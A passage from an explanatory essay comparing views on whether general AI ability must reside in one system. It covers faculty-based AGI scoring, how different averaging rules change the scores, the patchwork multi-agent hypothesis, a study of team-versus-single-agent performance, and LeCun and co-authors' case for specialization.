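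Since June, the average score on jobs that agents failed has risen from about 25% to 58%, where 100% is a full pass. A typical failed job is now more than half right, but somebody has to find the parts that are wrong.

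## Must general ability sit in a single system?

A system that can't do one part of a job might pass that part to another system that can. If this worked for every job, a group of systems could have general ability even though none of its members did. Some researchers still test for general ability in one system, and have listed the faculties it would need. Others expect general ability to come from networks of specialized systems, or think nobody should aim for it.

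### Ten faculties in one system

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- *Perception*: taking in sights, sounds and text.
- *Generation*: producing speech, text, movements and computer commands.
- *Attention*: focusing on the carton, while still noticing the dog.
- *Learning*: gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching.
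- *Memory*: keeping information over time, including a plan to buy milk on reaching the shop.
- *Reasoning*: drawing valid conclusions.
- *Metacognition*: monitoring one's own thinking, for example realising that one isn't sure which carton holds milk.
- *Executive functions*: planning, resisting a wrong impulse and switching to another approach.

The other two, *problem solving* and *social cognition*, combine several of these. Attention, metacognition and the executive functions do much of what a controller would do.

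Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They propose testing each faculty with unpublished tasks and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what share of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty. They have not yet scored any real system this way, and they report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

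They interpret a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness. Most people would have at least one such weakness. If the ten faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would be. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as versatile as most of the people in the sample.

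Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already scored two models on a similar list. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points:

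| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero for storage means that GPT-5 could not, for example, remember a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Much stronger models have come out since, so the profile is more useful as an illustration than as a description of current AI.

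The list deliberately leaves out movement and touch, so a system could score 100 without reaching two of Moravec's three peaks. Planning is worth only one point, so a system that can't plan at all could still score 99. The theory behind the list is older than AI testing, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the weights are a separate choice, which researchers should disclose.

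### How the scoring rule takes sides

Adding up the points amounts to taking an arithmetic mean, which lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 but no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, compares the arithmetic mean with stricter rules. All of them are versions of one formula, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores:

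M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

As p falls, weak scores have more influence on the result. (At p = 0 the formula has no direct value, but it approaches the geometric mean.) Compare a lopsided system, which scores 90 in nine faculties and 5 in the tenth, with a balanced one that scores 70 in all ten:

| Rule | Lopsided system | Balanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 81.5 | 70 |
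| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 67 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 33 | 70 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 5 | 70 |

The lopsided system wins under the first rule and loses under the other three. The right rule depends on how tasks use the faculties. The arithmetic mean suits faculties that can replace one another. A robot can find the milk either by remembering where it is or by looking, so good vision can make up for a poor memory. The minimum suits faculties that every task needs. If a robot forgets its goal after ten seconds, better eyesight won't help it finish an errand.

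The geometric mean lies between these two and suits tasks that need several faculties in turn, when the chances of success multiply. No single rule fits all ten faculties, because how much each one matters depends on the task. Hearing is useless for editing a document but essential for answering the phone.

For GPT-5, Fourati reports an arithmetic mean of 58% (a point above the published total), a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. The 16% is partly an artefact of replacing the zero for storage with one millionth, because the geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. Using a number a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean.

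Fourati prefers the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1, by which GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. In support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle test. This is weak evidence, because the puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

The choice of rule also affects which improvements look important. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 3 points out of 10 would increase the arithmetic mean of the published profile from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%, so a developer who used the geometric mean would work on memory first.

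All four rules give the same result, however, when every score is 100, which Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI. The choice of rule therefore affects how close to AGI a system seems, but not the standard for reaching it.

Researchers can also test whether one ability can replace another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows as a workaround for missing long-term storage, and say this workaround won't scale to tasks with weeks of accumulated context. But better memory software greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so software outside the model can supply part of what the model lacks, at least over the length of a game.

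### General ability from many specialists

If outside software can make up for a model's weaknesses, another AI system might too. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed a framework called *comprehensive AI services*. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each limited to certain tasks, than from one all-purpose agent.

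Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this into the *patchwork AGI hypothesis*. They suggest that general ability may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent. In their example, one agent has to write a financial report. It has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth write code to analyse the trends. It then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

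They expect such networks mainly for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This creates demand for specialized models and for software that sends each task to the right one.

Tomašev and colleagues think that the cost of connecting and deploying agents will determine how quickly this happens. Suppose a large model can write a report for $10, while four specialists would charge $1 each for their parts. The work changes hands three times, so the team is cheaper only if each handover costs less than $2. If these costs stay high, the network will remain sparse. If shared formats such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, reduce them to almost nothing, the network could grow very quickly.

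They worry that nobody would notice when such a network became generally intelligent, because safety tests mostly examine one system at a time. They propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.

One of their arguments weakens another. They point out that agents can be copies of the same model, which reduces conflict between them. But copies also share weaknesses. If a model can't judge distances, a thousand copies of it probably can't either. The hypothesis depends on agents that differ in what they can do, and these are harder to coordinate.

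Part of the disagreement with the first view is about what counts as one system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools and modules, partly because outsiders often can't separate them. Burnell and colleagues would therefore test the four report-writing agents as one system if a company sold them as a single product. A network of agents from different companies fits this approach less easily, because no single company offers the whole network.

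### What a team of agents gains and loses

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams of language-model agents do better than one agent. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six kinds of task and five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- an *independent* team, whose members work apart while a program joins their answers without comparing them;
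- a *centralised* team, where a leader divides up the task and checks the results;
- a *decentralised* team, whose members debate as equals;
- a *hybrid* team, with a leader and some direct messages between the others.

One of the models was no longer available for two of the tests, which left 260 combinations. The researchers gave every arrangement the same instructions and tools. They also matched the total computing budget, so each member of a team had less than a single agent had. For teams with a leader, the average success rates were:

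| Task | Single agent | Team with a leader | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Teams that debated did slightly better than single agents at web research (34.7%) and office work (66.4%). In Minecraft, a game in which players make objects from raw materials, every kind of team did much worse than single agents, and independent teams succeeded 17% of the time. Across all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse on average, so they had no general advantage.

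The records of the runs show why the results differed so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed doing. In financial analysis, different agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and the leader then combined their findings. Teams did better where the parts of the task were separate and worse where each step depended on the one before, as most steps do in the milk errand.

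Checking each other's work also mattered. Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work in independent teams as in single agents, but 4.4 times as much in teams with a leader. However, teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and test in software and command-line work. But debate between agents improved office work, although single agents succeeded well over 45% of the time there, and adding a leader harmed command-line work, although single agents succeeded less than 45% of the time. A stricter statistical check, which accounted for there being only six kinds of task, also reduced the rule to a tendency. Their statistical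 model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six kinds of task.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they leave out speed, the main practical reason to use a team. A single copy of the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem might have needed less computation than 10,000 copies did, but it would have taken a century, which is too long to wait.

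The study is a better test of dividing up work than of the patchwork hypothesis, because the agents in most teams were copies of one model with different instructions. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web research. Mixed teams with a leader did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and mixed teams that debated did 2 points better. In teams with a leader, strong workers mattered more than a strong leader. But mixing strong and weak models is not the same as combining different skills. Robots provide better evidence for that, since language models handled objects far better when a separate motor network produced the movements.

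The results do weaken the claim about the effort of connecting separate systems. These agents already shared a language and a message format, so connecting them took almost no work, yet a team with a leader averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. A common protocol makes it easy to send a message, but the agents still have to decide what to send and use part of their budget to read it. The problem of interfaces between a robot's modules therefore also affects agents that communicate in plain English.

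This overhead grows with the size of the team. By Kim and colleagues' formula, the number of turns rises with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than triples the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026), which studied agents that build applications, found a more favourable pattern for small teams. Total token use grew less than proportionally up to about eight agents, where use per agent was lowest, and more than proportionally beyond that. The study doesn't repeat Kim and colleagues' comparison, and token use alone doesn't show whether the applications were any better.

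*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares multi-agent systems with firms, which benefit from growth up to a point and then become less efficient. It suggests comparing two designs that differ by one agent to see whether the extra agent is worth adding.

### Is generality the wrong aim?

LeCun and three co-authors reject the goal that the other two views share. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Like Moravec, they think evolution fitted people for survival, and they add that people can't learn to do everything else well. For example, people can't find their way by echo at a high level, as bats do.

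Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the sense that a computer is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In Moravec's terms, Hassabis and Musk are describing the brain's potential, while LeCun and his co-authors are describing its performance under these limits.

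The argument for specialised machines rests partly on the *no free lunch theorem*, which implies that no learning method is best at every possible problem. A system that devotes all its resources to one task should therefore outperform one that divides the same resources among many. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design and training specific to that task. LeCun and his co-authors don't expect one AI to be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry.

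But the theorem covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about often have a lot in common. The paper accepts that learning related tasks together can help. In Toyota's comparison, robots that trained on many tasks before specialising usually beat robots that specialised from the start. This supports specialising as a final step, but not skipping general training.

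LeCun and his co-authors also propose a broader goal than their title suggests. *Superhuman adaptable intelligence* could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't. It doesn't have to possess all these skills at once. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new ones, and they criticise rival definitions for needing an ever-growing list of tests. But someone must also choose the tasks used to measure learning speed. LeCun and his co-authors say these tasks should be useful, but don't define "useful".

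The labour market gives them some support. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not with people chosen at random. A household with faulty wiring needs an electrician, who doesn't also need to be able to translate Greek.

Even so, an electrician uses many ordinary abilities that aren't part of her trade. She finds the house, understands a vague complaint, remembers which switch she turned off and notices that a child has come into the room. A machine that could only do wiring would need another system to do all this. That system would have to follow the work closely enough to recognize that the child mattered, and it would need the same abilities to work with a plumbing machine.

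LeCun and his co-authors accept that some work needs several specialists, and they want engineers to design the coordination instead of assuming it will happen. If the specialists covered every useful task, the coordinator would have to understand requests and judge results in all those fields, so it probably couldn't be a specialist itself.
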